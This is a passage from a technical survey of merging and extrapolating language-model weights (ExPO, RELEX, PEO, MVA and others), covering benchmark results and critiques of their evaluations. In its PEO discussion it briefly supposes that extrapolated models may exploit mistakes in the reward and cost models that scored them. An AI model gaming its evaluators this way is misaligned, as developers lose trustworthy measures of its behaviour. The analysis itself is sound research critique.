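Many open models are released in two versions, a pre-trained base model and an instruction-tuned model. Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025), in *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, mixed the two versions of Gemma-3, Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.1 models with up to 27 billion parameters. The reference model here is the base model, so Δ includes everything that post-training changed.

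Their main concern is calibration. A well-calibrated model is right about 70 percent of the time when it is 70 percent confident. Expected calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of answers with similar confidence, so zero is ideal. Instruction tuning worsened calibration in every model tested. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, average confidence rose from around 40 percent to over 90 percent without a matching rise in accuracy.

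The table shows straight-line mixtures for Gemma-3-12B. MMLU-Pro tests knowledge with ten-option questions, and IFEval checks whether answers obey explicit instructions such as a minimum length. The mathematics problems come from the hardest level of the MATH benchmark.

| t | MMLU-Pro accuracy | MMLU-Pro calibration error | IFEval | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base) | 42.4 | 0.02 | 19.4 | 16.3 |
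| 0.3 | 44.1 | 0.17 | 34.8 | 32.6 |
| 0.5 | 44.0 | 0.27 | 46.4 | 43.3 |
| 0.7 | 43.2 | 0.35 | 55.5 | 48.7 |
| 0.9 | 41.4 | 0.43 | 75.1 | 55.9 |
| 1 (instruction-tuned) | 39.8 | 0.53 | 77.1 | 55.8 |

On MMLU-Pro, the mixtures from t = 0.1 to 0.7 were more accurate than both endpoints. At the midpoint, the mixture scored 44.0 percent, while the average of the endpoints' scores was 41.1. Its mathematics score was 43.3, compared with an average of 36.1. Calibration error rose roughly in proportion to t.

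Instruction-following scores on IFEval behaved differently for this model, falling below the straight line for every t up to 0.7 and rising above it only at 0.8 and 0.9. The trade-off between instruction-following and calibration therefore improved only near the instruction-tuned end. At t = 0.9, the model lost 2 points on IFEval, and its calibration error fell by a fifth.

Hu and colleagues mostly used spherical interpolation, which follows an arc between the two models instead of a straight line. For Gemma-3-12B, the two methods gave nearly the same results. With spherical interpolation, the best mixtures of the 12- and 27-billion-parameter Gemma models beat the instruction-tuned versions by more than 4 points on MMLU-Pro. Instruction tuning had lowered both models' scores, so this comparison favors the mixtures. The mixtures' gains over the higher-scoring base models were 1.9 and 2.5 points.

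The best coefficient for MMLU-Pro and GPQA settled around 0.4 to 0.5 as models grew, and Hu and colleagues suggest 0.5 as a simple default. That default works better for knowledge questions than for an assistant. Even at t = 0.9, some models scored much lower on the instruction-following benchmark IFEval, with Qwen2.5-7B falling from 71.4 to 56.8 and Llama-3.1-8B from 73.0 to 39.2.

Safety behavior also declined quickly. On ToxiGen, a test based on hate speech, the instruction-tuned Gemma-3-12B had a safety score of 86.4 and the base model 43.2. At t = 0.9 the score had fallen to 58.2, while linear interpolation between the two scores would give 82.1. Qwen2.5-7B fell from 82.8 to 58.1, slightly below its base model's 60.3. This contradicts the paper's claim that no mixture is less safe than the base model, although the difference is small. Scores on a test of hazardous knowledge changed by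 only a few points, so the mixtures mainly lost safety behavior and gained little dangerous knowledge.

The same mixtures can therefore satisfy the connectivity hypothesis for accuracy but violate it for safety. A developer who picks t using only accuracy and calibration would not notice the failure on safety.

It is unclear why some mixtures beat both endpoints. Hu and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning ends in a sharp, overconfident minimum of the loss, and that moving back leads toward a flatter region around the base model, but they offer no formal theory. Overconfidence cannot fully explain the improvement, because the standard remedy, rescaling a model's confidence, doesn't change how it ranks the answers and so doesn't change its accuracy.

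### Going back toward the start during training

*WARP* (Ramé, Ferret and colleagues, 2024) had already used the same segment of the line in reinforcement learning. It addresses the conflict between gaining reward and staying close to the starting model by merging parameters at three stages. One of these merges, linear interpolation towards initialization, combines a trained model with the checkpoint it started from.

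*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) uses this step to choose the starting point for each new round of training:

next start = (1 − η) × previous start + η × trained model.

With η = 1, each round continues from the latest model. This preserves all the progress, but outputs may lose so much variety that later rounds have nothing to improve. Later rounds may also be unable to unlearn bad behavior from earlier ones. A smaller η keeps part of each round's change and leaves more room to correct it. The next round's KL penalty then measures distance from the new starting point, so several rounds can move further from the original model than one round could.

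### Beyond the aligned model

For Gemma-3-12B, extrapolating past the instruction-tuned version only did harm. The IFEval score fell to 75.4 at t = 1.1 and to 10.3 at t = 2. Extrapolation works better when the reference model has already had supervised fine-tuning and Δ contains only the later preference training, because that step is much smaller. In the chat model zephyr-7b-dpo, preference training moved the parameters about 1/28 as far as supervised fine-tuning did.

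Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Model Extrapolation Expedites Alignment*, exploit this with a method called ExPO. It takes the model after supervised fine-tuning, θ0, and the model after preference training, θ1, and computes

θ2 = θ1 + α(θ1 − θ0), with α > 0.

This is the point t = 1 + α on the line, with a coefficient of 1 + α on the aligned model and −α on the reference model. Bone Soup's final step uses the same formula.

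The argument for ExPO starts from a score ω(θ) that measures how well a model matches human preferences. If Δ is small, the score changes approximately linearly along the line:

ω(θ0 + tΔ) ≈ ω(θ0) + t × ∇ω(θ0)·Δ.

Setting t = 1 shows that the slope, ∇ω(θ0)·Δ, is about ω(θ1) − ω(θ0), which is positive if preference training raised the score. Moving a further αΔ should then raise the score by about α times the gain from training.

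The argument holds only if the score is still rising at θ1, which means that training stopped before the best point on the line. In their quadratic analysis, Rame and colleagues assumed instead that each run reaches the peak of its reward, so any further step lowers it. If the score along the line is a parabola with its peak at t*, extrapolation beats the aligned model only when t* is above 1 and α is below 2(t* − 1). With a peak at 1.3, the best α is 0.3, and the gain falls to zero at 0.6.

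To check the approximation, Zheng and colleagues used two reward models to score interpolated versions of several open models. The scores rose steadily from t = 0 to t = 1. This is consistent with the argument but does not test its crucial part, because the scores would also rise over this range if they peaked at t = 1.

### Shortened training runs

The controlled experiments are a better test. Zheng and colleagues retrained zephyr-7b-dpo but stopped after 10, 20 or 40 percent of the 478 steps. The full run passes through the data once, so each of these models saw only that share of the data. For each model, the researchers chose the α with the highest average score from a reward model, RM-Mistral-7B, on 1,000 held-out instructions.

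They then tested the models on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark of 805 instructions in which GPT-4 Turbo compares each answer with one from GPT-4. The length-controlled win rate corrects for GPT-4 Turbo's bias toward long answers. Before preference training, the model's win rate was 8.7 percent.

| Share of training | Chosen α | Win rate before ExPO | Win rate after | Reward gain predicted | Reward gain observed |
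|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8.0 | 10.4% | 16.3% | 4.40 | 2.60 |
| 20% | 2.5 | 12.9% | 21.3% | 3.20 | 2.25 |
| 40% | 0.5 | 14.6% | 16.6% | 1.18 | 0.98 |
| 100% | 0.3 | 17.3% | 20.2% | 0.82 | 0.36 |

The predicted gain is α times the reward that training had already added. The observed gain was always smaller, between 44 and 83 percent of the prediction. This is expected if the reward flattens as the model approaches a peak. The linear approximation therefore gets the direction right but cannot be used to choose α, so the method must search for it.

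After extrapolation, the model with 20 percent of the training beat the fully trained one by 4 points. Training and extrapolating it took about 3 GPU hours, including half an hour to search for α, compared with 12 for full training. The result required a large step of α = 2.5, so a search limited to values up to 0.5, as in Zheng and colleagues' later experiments, would have missed it.

As with averaging, the model that performs best on its own need not be the best one to extrapolate from. After extrapolation, the model with 20 percent of the training also beat the one with 40 percent, which Zheng and colleagues attribute to a bias toward long answers that the models pick up from the data. The choice of optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into parameter changes, had a similar effect. At 20 percent of the steps, AdaGrad produced the weakest of three source models but the best one after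 extrapolation, with α = 15. RMSprop did the reverse.

The search for α does not fully explain the higher win rates, because the judge was not the model used to choose α. However, GPT-4 labeled the preference data for these runs and a GPT-4 model judged the results, so ExPO may partly have amplified preferences specific to GPT-4. No humans evaluated the results.

### Twelve released models

Zheng and colleagues also applied ExPO to twelve open models with 1.8 to 70 billion parameters, which other groups had trained with DPO or reinforcement learning. For these models, they tried only α = 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5. The length-controlled win rate rose for all twelve, by an average of 2.1 points. The smallest gain was 0.3 points, and the largest was 4.5 points, for Tulu-2-70B, which rose from 21.2 to 25.7 percent.

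The raw win rates rose about twice as much, by 4.4 points on average, so longer answers probably account for part of that gain. On MT-Bench, where GPT-4 scores conversations from 1 to 10, the average gain was only 0.12. These modest gains suggest that the best points on the lines lie beyond the released models, at least by these judges' standards.

ExPO does not depend on one training algorithm. In another test, Zheng and colleagues applied it to models that other researchers had trained with seven preference-learning methods from each of two checkpoints, a Mistral and a LLaMA-3. It raised the reward in 13 of the 14 cases. Some of the gains were tiny, and the scores come from the same held-out instructions used to choose α, so they are weaker evidence than the AlpacaEval results.

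Extrapolation also amplifies the unwanted effects of alignment. In the shortened runs, preference training had improved scores on TruthfulQA, a test of truthfulness, and lowered them on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. ExPO raised the TruthfulQA scores further and lowered the GSM8K scores further. Changing t also changes every other ability that differs between θ0 and θ1, so a single number for alignment is not enough to show these effects.

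### Straight paths in reinforcement learning

ExPO uses only the models at the start and end of a training run. Checkpoints saved during training show whether it follows a straight line between them. In 2026, two groups studied this for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks each answer, for example by comparing it with the known solution to a mathematics problem.

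Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models*, fitted a straight line to each parameter's value over training and measured the fit with R², which is 1 for a perfect fit. Across twelve RLVR runs with different algorithms and models of up to 32 billion parameters, the median R² was between 0.73 and 0.87, compared with 0.43 for a supervised run. This difference is more informative than the absolute values, because even a parameter that drifts at random will often show some trend. The log-probabilities of individual tokens also changed almost linearly.

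Training still followed a straight path when the researchers raised the learning rate tenfold, which suggests that a small learning rate was not the cause. The pattern also persisted when they changed the optimizer or removed supervised fine-tuning before RLVR. Wang and colleagues attribute it to noise in the reward. RLVR gives every token in an answer the same credit, based on whether the final result is correct, so it penalizes good steps in failed solutions. Over many answers these errors largely cancel, leaving a steady push toward the patterns most common in successful answers.

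Their theorem makes this precise for GRPO, a widely used RLVR algorithm, in a simplified form. Let p be the share of correct answers and v the average gradient of the log-probability of correct answers, computed at the start of training. Near the starting point, the training gradient is approximately

√(p/(1 − p)) × v.

The direction v is fixed, and the factor multiplying it only ranges from 0.5 to 2 as p rises from 0.2 to 0.8. The theorem assumes that the model's gradients barely change during training, which may not hold in long runs. In experiments that support the theorem, adding noise to supervised training raised the median R² from 0.43 to as much as 0.58, though too much noise lowered it again. Noise therefore explains only part of the difference between the two kinds of training.

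If the path is straight, two checkpoints are enough to predict a later one. From the parameters at steps s0 and s1, the prediction for step s is

θ(s0) + β(θ(s1) − θ(s0)), with β = (s − s0)/(s1 − s0).

When s0 = 0, this is ExPO with α = β − 1, except that the target is a particular training step. With anchors at steps 0 and 300, accuracy on problems from the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) rose as the target moved further away, peaked near step 900 (β = 3, or α = 2), and then declined. Any error in the estimated direction grows in proportion to β, so beyond some point the error outweighs the progress.

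The remedy is to extrapolate in stages. Wang and colleagues alternated 20 steps of real training with an extrapolation equivalent to 100 more, so that each new stretch of training corrected the direction. After 180 real steps, the model passed 38 percent on AIME, which took ordinary training 1,100 steps. The speedup was smaller for a higher target. To reach 40 percent, the best schedule reported took 900 real steps and was only 1.6 times as fast as ordinary training.

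Extrapolating the logits instead of the parameters gave a different benefit. Average accuracy across three mathematics tests and a coding test rose from 44.8 percent with ordinary training to 46.7 percent, apparently because the extrapolated model avoided the damage that long RLVR runs can cause.

All of this concerns tasks whose answers a program can check. Wang and colleagues leave open whether training on a learned reward model, as in RLHF, follows equally straight paths. ExPO improves DPO and RLHF models, so extrapolation can help there, but these gains do not show that the training path was straight.

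### RELEX

Two checkpoints contain the noise of individual training steps as well as the general trend. Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *You Only Need Minimal RLVR Training*, reduce this noise with a method called RELEX, which uses every checkpoint from the first part of a run. For each parameter matrix, it lists the change from the starting model at every step and finds the single direction v that accounts for as much of this change as possible. The change at step s is then approximately c(s)v, where c(s) is a number. RELEX fits a line c(s) = as + b and predicts the matrix at a later step S as

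W0 + (aS + b)v,

where W0 is the matrix before training. The direction v is itself a combination of the observed changes. The result is therefore an affine mixture of the saved checkpoints, with separate coefficients for each parameter matrix.

The fit is much closer than it is for individual parameters, with R² above 0.98 for most matrices. Wei and colleagues trained three Qwen models on mathematics for 500 steps and compared extrapolations from the first 75 or 100 steps. Each table cell shows accuracy on the MATH benchmark, followed by the average over MATH and five competition-style tests.

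| Method | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before RLVR | 48.2 / 19.1 | 64.0 / 26.2 | 73.9 / 30.8 |
| ExPO | 67.7 / 27.2 | 82.7 / 39.8 | 85.5 / 41.7 |
| Two-checkpoint extrapolation | 70.4 / 28.3 | 82.8 / 40.3 | 87.2 / 43.7 |
| RELEX | 71.6 / 30.0 | 85.6 / 43.0 | 87.4 / 46.2 |
| Full RLVR | 71.5 / 28.4 | 85.5 / 42.3 | 88.5 / 47.1 |

RELEX beat ExPO by 1.9 to 3.9 points on MATH and came close to full training with 15 to 20 percent of the steps. Part of the gap must come from how ExPO was set up, because two-checkpoint extrapolation uses the same kind of formula and did better on all three models. An ablation on the smallest model is a cleaner test of the single direction's value. Fitting lines to the raw parameters gave 70.7 percent at step 500, compared with 71.6 for RELEX. Adding more directions did not help.

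The comparison also slightly favors RELEX because the table uses, for each model, the best of the four observation windows that Wei and colleagues tried, judged by MATH accuracy at step 500. A developer would have to choose a window without knowing which would do best, and no single rule worked for all the models. At step 1,000, a 125-step window kept Qwen3-8B at 85.6 percent but left Qwen3-4B at 50.9 percent. With a 50-step window, Qwen3-8B reached 86.2 percent at step 400 and then fell to 22.7 percent at step 1,000, far below its accuracy before any RLVR.

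An extrapolated model can also match the accuracy of full training while differing from the fully trained model. For Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, Wei and colleagues compared the parameter change RELEX predicted at step 500 with the actual change. The predicted change was 2.7 times as large, and the average cosine similarity between the two was 0.35, where 1 would mean the same direction. Both models solved the MATH problems equally well, but tests of the fully trained model would not establish how the extrapolated one behaves on anything else.

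## Going beyond the source models with several objectives at once

A single aligned model can only be extrapolated in one direction, away from the reference model. When there are two source models, a developer can choose a separate coefficient for each task vector, so the possible mixtures fill a plane. The best mixture for two objectives may lie outside the triangle formed by the reference model and the two source models, even if each source model already maximizes its own reward.

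### The two-parameter example with a reference model

The earlier example from Xie and colleagues has source models at (1, 1) and (3, −1) but no reference model. Suppose that both were fine-tuned from a reference model at (3, 1). This model already has the ideal y for the first reward and the ideal x for the second. The first training run therefore changes only x, the second changes only y, and the task vectors are Δ1 = (−2, 0) and Δ2 = (0, −2). With coefficients w1 and w2, the mixture is at

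(3 − 2w1, 1 − 2w2).

Each coefficient controls one parameter, which is not possible when mixing only the source models. For a user who cares equally about both rewards, coefficients of 0.5 and 0.8 reach the optimum, (2, −0.6), exactly. They sum to 1.3, so the reference model's coefficient is −0.3 and the mixture is an extrapolation.

Other users' optima are also within reach. For a preference weight of m on the second reward, the best coefficients are

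w1 = 1 − m, w2 = 4m/(1 + 3m).

In the best mixture, neither model's coefficient ever exceeds one, but the two coefficients sum to more than one whenever the user cares about both rewards. The mixture therefore keeps more of each fine-tuning than an average would, without amplifying either.

A simpler approach is to apply ExPO's formula to the plain average, which moves it further from the reference model by α times the difference between the two. Both task vectors then have the coefficient (1 + α)/2, and the mean reward is −3.5 + 3α − 3.5α².

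| Mixture | Coefficients on Δ1 and Δ2 | First reward | Second reward | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 0.5, 0.5 | −2.00 | −5.00 | −3.50 |
| Stretched, α = 3/7 | 0.71, 0.71 | −2.37 | −3.35 | −2.86 |
| Stretched, α = 6/7 | 0.93, 0.93 | −3.47 | −3.53 | −3.50 |
| Stretched, α = 1 | 1, 1 | −4.00 | −4.00 | −4.00 |
| Separate coefficients, best mean | 0.5, 0.8 | −3.56 | −1.64 | −2.60 |
| Separate coefficients, better on both | 0.7, 0.63 | −1.95 | −4.15 | −3.05 |

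Stretching helps most at α = 3/7, and beyond α = 6/7 the result is worse than the plain average. Even the best stretch lowers the first reward, so it only improves the balance between the rewards for this user. Separate coefficients of 0.7 and 0.63 improve both rewards.

The result in this illustration depends on where the reference model lies. If the reference model were at (1, −1), training could reach the same two source models, but the best coefficients would be 0.2 and 0.5. The optimum would lie inside the triangle, and moving the plain average any farther from the reference model would lower the mean reward. In a real network, the developer cannot see which case applies. The plane through the three models is also a tiny part of the parameter space, so it may not contain the optimum.

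Bone Soup calculates its negative coefficients from the reward mixes used to train its source models, which Xie and colleagues call an interpretable extrapolation. When each source model is trained on a single objective, no such formula applies, so developers have to search for good coefficients.

### Post-training extrapolation for helpfulness and harmlessness

Liu (2025), in *PEO*, carried out such a search. The name is short for post-training extrapolation optimization, a method with three phases. The first uses DPO to train one source model for harmlessness and one for helpfulness, both from the same supervised checkpoint. The second interpolates between them with a convex mixture, θG = λ1θ1 + λ2θ2. The third adds more of each task vector, with positive coefficients φ1 and φ2:

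θG⁺ = θG + φ1Δ1 + φ2Δ2.

Replacing each θi with θ0 + Δi shows that the result is

θ0 + (λ1 + φ1)Δ1 + (λ2 + φ2)Δ2.

The reference model's coefficient is −(φ1 + φ2), which makes every such mixture an extrapolation. Only the sums λi + φi affect the result, so the last two phases amount to choosing one coefficient for each task vector.

Liu's justification uses the same link between task vectors and gradient steps that helps explain averaging. Adding task vectors would then continue training on a weighted sum of the rewards, without computing new gradients. The approximation weakens as the mixture moves away from the reference model, and Liu describes the theory as a sketch.

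The training data came from BeaverTails, a collection of answers labeled separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. Liu built one set of pairs in which the preferred answer was more helpful and another in which it was more harmless. The four base models were Llama1-7B, Llama3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2B. For each, the search space contained seven interpolations and six values for each extrapolation coefficient, or 252 combinations, and Liu tuned the coefficients on 1,000 held-out BeaverTails prompts. These were the best settings:

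| Base model | Harmless task vector | Helpful task vector | Reference model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama1-7B and Llama3-8B | 1.75 | 0.5 | −1.25 |
| Mistral-7B | 1.75 | 1 | −1.75 |
| Gemma-2B | 2 | 0.5 | −1.5 |

In all four cases, the interpolation phase selected the harmless model alone. The final mixtures therefore extrapolate strongly from the harmless model and add some of the helpful task vector. They lie much further outside the triangle than the optimum in the two-parameter example.

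Liu then tested these mixtures on five other collections of prompts. A reward model scored helpfulness, where higher is better, and a cost model scored harm, where lower is better. The table shows the results for Llama1-7B. Its last column gives the lowest cost among the other methods, which included Safe RLHF, a reinforcement learning method that uses both a reward model and a cost model.

| Prompts | Averaged model: helpfulness, cost | PEO: helpfulness, cost | Lowest cost of any other method |
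|---|---|---|---|
| Koala | 3.93, −10.02 | 12.81, −11.14 | −10.26 (harmless model) |
| Vicuna | 5.58, −15.42 | 15.35, −15.30 | −15.84 (harmless model) |
| WizardLM | 3.62, −10.96 | 13.65, −12.09 | −11.76 (Safe RLHF) |
| Anthropic's helpful and harmless data | 4.11, −9.55 | 13.59, −12.67 | −15.03 (Safe RLHF) |
| AlpacaEval | 3.01, −11.15 | 13.11, −12.37 | −11.49 (harmless model) |

Across the four base models and five collections, PEO had the highest helpfulness score in all 20 cases and the lowest cost in 16. On the Vicuna prompts, PEO led on harmlessness only with Gemma-2B, and the plain average had a lower cost than PEO with both Llama models. On Anthropic's data, all three versions of Safe RLHF had a lower cost than PEO.

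### Did both objectives really improve?

Liu concludes that PEO improves helpfulness and harmlessness jointly. By these scores it usually does, but the same reward and cost models guided the search for coefficients and scored the final test. Testing on new prompts shows that the coefficients were not tuned to particular questions, but not whether the mixtures exploit mistakes in the two scoring models, because those mistakes would raise the test scores too. Scoring the answers with a second set of models would help and requires no new training. *Which Preferences to Train On?*, for example, re-scored every method's existing answers with reward models not used in training.

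The size of the gains is another reason for caution. On the Koala prompts, Llama1-7B's helpfulness score rose from 1.51 to 5.24 with helpfulness training and to 4.07 with harmlessness training. If the score changed linearly with the coefficients, the chosen mixture would reach about 7.9, but it reached 12.81. ExPO's gains, in contrast, always fell short of the linear prediction. Helpfulness training lowered Gemma-2B's helpfulness score on all five collections, yet the extrapolated model scored 2.0 to 4.5 points above the starting checkpoint. Extrapolating this far may have produced some new behavior that the reward model scores highly, such as longer answers. Liu reports neither answer lengths nor human judgments, so it is hard to tell whether this behavior is an improvement.

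The objectives also conflicted less than usual. On the Koala prompts, harmlessness training made Llama1-7B more helpful than the starting checkpoint, and helpfulness training made it less harmful, lowering its cost score from −8.88 to −9.97. When each task vector improves both scores, increasing either coefficient should improve both up to a point. PEO's success is therefore weaker evidence about how it handles conflicting objectives. In Liu's sensitivity tests, a larger coefficient on the helpful task vector generally made the model less harmless. Both scores improved together only when the coefficient on the harmless task vector was near its best value.

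A few sample answers suggest that extrapolation changed the model's behavior as well as its scores. When asked how to hide a dead body, both Llama3-8B source models and their average offered suggestions, while the extrapolated model told the user to contact the authorities. In another example, a user asked for the home address of a company's founder. The helpful model supplied one and the harmless model refused. The extrapolated model declined to give a home address but offered the address of the company's headquarters. This appears to be the same address the helpful model had given as the founder's home, although the published answers blank out the details.

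### Subtracting models trained on reversed preferences

Liang, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors*, leave the convex hull by subtracting deliberately bad models. For each objective, they run DPO twice, once on the usual pairs and once with the preferred and rejected answers swapped. This produces a helpful, an unhelpful, a harmless and a harmful model. The mixture is

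θ0 + η1(θhelpful − θunhelpful) + η2(θharmless − θharmful).

The reference model keeps a coefficient of one, and the two bad models have negative coefficients. Swapping the labels reverses the first gradient step of DPO, so if training changed the parameters only slightly, each difference would be about twice an ordinary task vector. The default setting, η1 = η2 = 1, would then be close to θ0 + 2Δ1 + 2Δ2.

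On three base models, these mixtures were more helpful than rewarded soups but less harmless, according to learned scoring models and GPT-4o. With LLaMA-3.1-8B, GPT-4o gave the mixture 6.09 for helpfulness and 8.04 for harmlessness, compared with 5.81 and 8.60 for the soup. However, a toxicity classifier rated the mixture's answers as less harmful than the soup's on both Llama models. The comparison does not isolate the effect of subtraction, because Liang and colleagues trained the soups with PPO and their own models with DPO. Their method also requires the developer to train and store a harmful model, which is an unusual drawback for a safety technique.

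### Decorrelated task vectors

Xu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Value Alignment for LLMs via Value Decorrelation and Extrapolation*, combine extrapolation with a change to how the source models are trained. They argue that task vectors interfere with each other because they are statistically dependent. Their method, MVA, trains the source models one after another with DPO and adds a penalty from the second model onward. The loss for model i is

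DPO loss + α × (the sum of HSIC(Δi, Δj) over all earlier models j).

HSIC, the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion, measures whether two quantities are related across m paired samples. It uses two m-by-m tables, K and L, which record how similar each sample is to every other sample in the first quantity and in the second. The estimate is

tr(KHLH)/(m − 1)²,

where H subtracts averages and tr adds up the diagonal. The result is large when samples that are similar in the first quantity are also similar in the second, and close to zero when there is no such pattern. It can detect nonlinear relationships, which a requirement that the task vectors be at right angles would miss. When the researchers used that simpler requirement instead, the front was generally lower.

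In the theory behind the penalty, Xu and colleagues measure interference by the inner product of the two losses' gradients and treat a large value as harmful. But objectives conflict when the inner product is negative, whereas a positive value means that a small gradient step on one loss also lowers the other. Removing all dependence should therefore help when the objectives conflict, but it can also discard changes that serve both.

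Real gradients seem to contain both kinds of change. *MAPES* (Kim and Lee, 2026) compared the gradients for instruction following, honesty, helpfulness and truthfulness at the start of training. The average cosine similarity between pairs was 0.51, so the gradients broadly agreed, but their signs differed on about 71 percent of the parameters examined. If that figure counts every parameter where the four signs were not all the same, random signs would give 87.5 percent.

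In its second stage, MVA chooses each coefficient independently between 0 and a limit C, which is 1 in the experiments, so no task vector becomes longer than it was after training. A mixture can still leave the convex hull, but only when its coefficients sum to more than 1. The best coefficients in the two-parameter example, 0.5 and 0.8, are both within the limit and sum to 1.3. Half of the permitted range lies outside the hull with two objectives, and five sixths with three. MVA scores the candidate mixtures on validation prompts and keeps only their Pareto front.

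The researchers started from LLaMA2-7B and used Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data as well as BeaverTails. On both datasets, MVA's front lay above those of rewarded soups and several forms of multi-objective DPO. GPT-4 preferred MVA's answers to those of the other methods on most measures. This is better evidence than a reward score alone, because the researchers did not use GPT-4 to choose the coefficients. MVA also mostly beat rewarded soups when honesty was added as a third objective.

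An ablation on Anthropic's data separates the two stages:

| Version | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | −0.43 | −0.33 |
| Neither stage | −0.14 | 0.10 |
| Extrapolation only | 0.66 | 0.33 |
| Decorrelation only | 1.56 | 0.52 |
| Both | 1.66 | 0.61 |

Extrapolation adds 0.80 to helpfulness and 0.23 to harmlessness without decorrelation, but only 0.10 and 0.09 with it. Xu and colleagues conclude from the table that decorrelation is crucial for extrapolation, but the gains from the two stages seem to overlap. Most of the gain comes from decorrelation, which improves even a plain convex mixture. The paper reports no repeated runs for this table, so the gain of about 0.1 from adding extrapolation after decorrelation could be noise.

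Independence may not be the only reason decorrelation helps. Xu and colleagues also found that the decorrelated task vectors were closer together than ordinary ones, even though they were closer to orthogonal. Unless the ordinary task vectors pointed in opposite directions, this is possible only if the penalty also shortened the task vectors. The penalty could do this because MVA measures similarity with a Gaussian function of distance. If the function's width is fixed, shrinking all the changes toward zero also lowers the penalty. Shorter task vectors keep the source models near the reference model, which makes averaging safer even without independence. A comparison with source models trained under a stronger KL penalty could separate the two explanations, but the paper does not include one.

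### Code models trained with looser and stricter tests

Extrapolation can also extend the line through two source models, with no reference model in the mixture. Zheng, Chambon and colleagues (2026), who are not the group that developed ExPO, tested this in *Correctness vs Efficiency* on models that write programs for coding competitions. These programs must give correct answers within time and memory limits, but a slow brute-force program can pass if the tests use only small inputs.

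The researchers used this to create rewards that differ only in how long the test inputs can be. They trained a separate model on each reward with reinforcement learning, starting from the same supervised checkpoint. The loosest reward required a program to pass only the tests with inputs shorter than 100 characters. Others raised the limit in steps up to a million characters, and the strictest included every test. The main experiments used a model with 32 billion parameters in three settings: reasoning alone, reasoning with a Python tool, and working in a computer terminal.

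They evaluated all the models on LiveCodeBench, a collection of competition problems, with the full set of tests. On hard problems, stricter training led to fewer time and memory failures but more wrong answers and crashes. In the reasoning setting, a model trained with inputs of up to 1,000 characters exceeded the time or memory limit in 17.3 percent of attempts and gave wrong answers or crashed in 37.5 percent. For the model trained with all tests, the figures were 8.7 and 49.0 percent. Both models solved about 62 percent of the full benchmark.

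One problem is to find where horizontal bars come to rest as they fall through a grid. The loosely trained model tried several clever solutions, dropped them and submitted a direct simulation, which passed in all five attempts. The strictly trained model began with a more sophisticated data structure and gave wrong answers in all five attempts.

Some slow programs might also have been incorrect, so the researchers reran them with 100 times as much time and asked a language model to judge those that still failed. This reclassified 5 to 32 percent of the slow programs as incorrect, but the trade-off remained.

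They then mixed the models trained with a loose and a strict reward:

θ(α) = (1 − α)θloose + αθstrict.

With α between 0 and 1, the mixtures reproduced the trade-off that had otherwise required a full series of training runs. Above 1, programs exceeded their limits even less often than the strict model's, but more of them were incorrect. Below 0, the reverse happened. For the model with the Python tool, the share of hard problems solved stayed nearly flat from α = −0.5 to 1.5. Outside that range, it fell as the model ran out of tokens more often before giving a usable answer. The stable range was narrower for a 7-billion-parameter model. The trade-off continued most cleanly in the terminal setting, while the reasoning setting was noisier and deteriorated sooner.

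Extrapolation also made correct programs faster. At α = 2, or 2θstrict − θloose, the extrapolated model's programs ran on average 1.14 times as fast as the strict model's on the 141 medium and hard problems that both models solved. Where the strict model's programs took more than a second, the extrapolated model's were on average 1.30 times as fast and were faster in 71 percent of the comparisons. These figures leave out any problem that extrapolation caused the model to fail.

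The solve rate is flat, but the set of problems solved changes substantially with α. Across the mixtures tested, 24 percent of the hard problems were always solved, 28 percent were never solved, and the rest were solved only at some values of α. A developer can exploit this by dividing a fixed number of attempts among several mixtures. Together, mixtures between the two models solved 79 of the 123 hard problems, and adding extrapolated mixtures raised the total to 88, compared with 66 for the best single model. In competitions, where running tests can identify a correct solution, an extrapolated model can be useful even if it is no better overall.

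### Extending a frontier and lifting it

A mixture can go beyond the source models without being better than them. Extrapolation extends a frontier when the new models lie past its ends, improving one objective further at the expense of the other. It lifts a frontier when the new models dominate old ones. The code mixtures extend the frontier, since each reduction in slow programs comes with more incorrect ones. In the two-parameter example, coefficients of 0.7 and 0.63 lift the frontier, because the mixture beats the plain average on both rewards.

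A developer who wants to suppress one behavior as far as possible may only need to extend the trade-off frontier. Zheng and colleagues suggest training a model with a loose reward to amplify an unwanted behavior, then extrapolating from it past the strict model to suppress that behavior. A better balance between helpfulness and harmlessness requires lifting the frontier. PEO and MVA both do this relative to averaging, according to their own scores. Preference vectors instead increase helpfulness but reduce harmlessness, at least according to the reward models and GPT-4o.

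Hypervolume does not distinguish extending a front from lifting it. The four invented models in the earlier table have a hypervolume of 29. Adding a model with scores of 10 and 0.5 extends the front and raises the hypervolume to 29.5. Raising model B's harmlessness from 4 to 4.125 instead lifts the front and also gives 29.5, but users get a better balanced model. Showing that extrapolation lifts a front therefore requires a direct comparison, such as harmlessness at equal helpfulness.

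Extrapolation may not even extend the trade-off between two models. Zheng and colleagues mixed a model trained to solve problems on the first attempt with one trained to succeed at least once in eight attempts. Mixtures between the two traced a smooth trade-off, but extrapolating to α = −0.5 and 1.5 gave worse results for both single attempts and 100 attempts. The two models differed in training stage as well as reward, so the difference between their weights did not isolate one behavior.

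The same group tried to improve on the code frontier through training. They first gave a program partial credit for each input limit it passed. This reward equals the average of the six rewards used in the separate runs, so by the product rule for output probabilities, its ideal model is a geometric mean of the ideal models for those rewards. In practice, the trained models were on the existing frontier.

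The second attempt gave the model new information after a failure by adding the failed program and a summary of how it had failed to the training prompt. A control run received the same number of extra attempts without this information. In the reasoning setting, the informed model had fewer failures of both kinds than with standard training, and it solved 62.6 percent of the full benchmark, compared with 61.2 percent for the control. On hard problems, the two were almost equal, at 30.9 and 30.8 percent. The gains in other settings were smaller and less consistent, and the researchers treat the result as exploratory.

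## How extrapolated models fail

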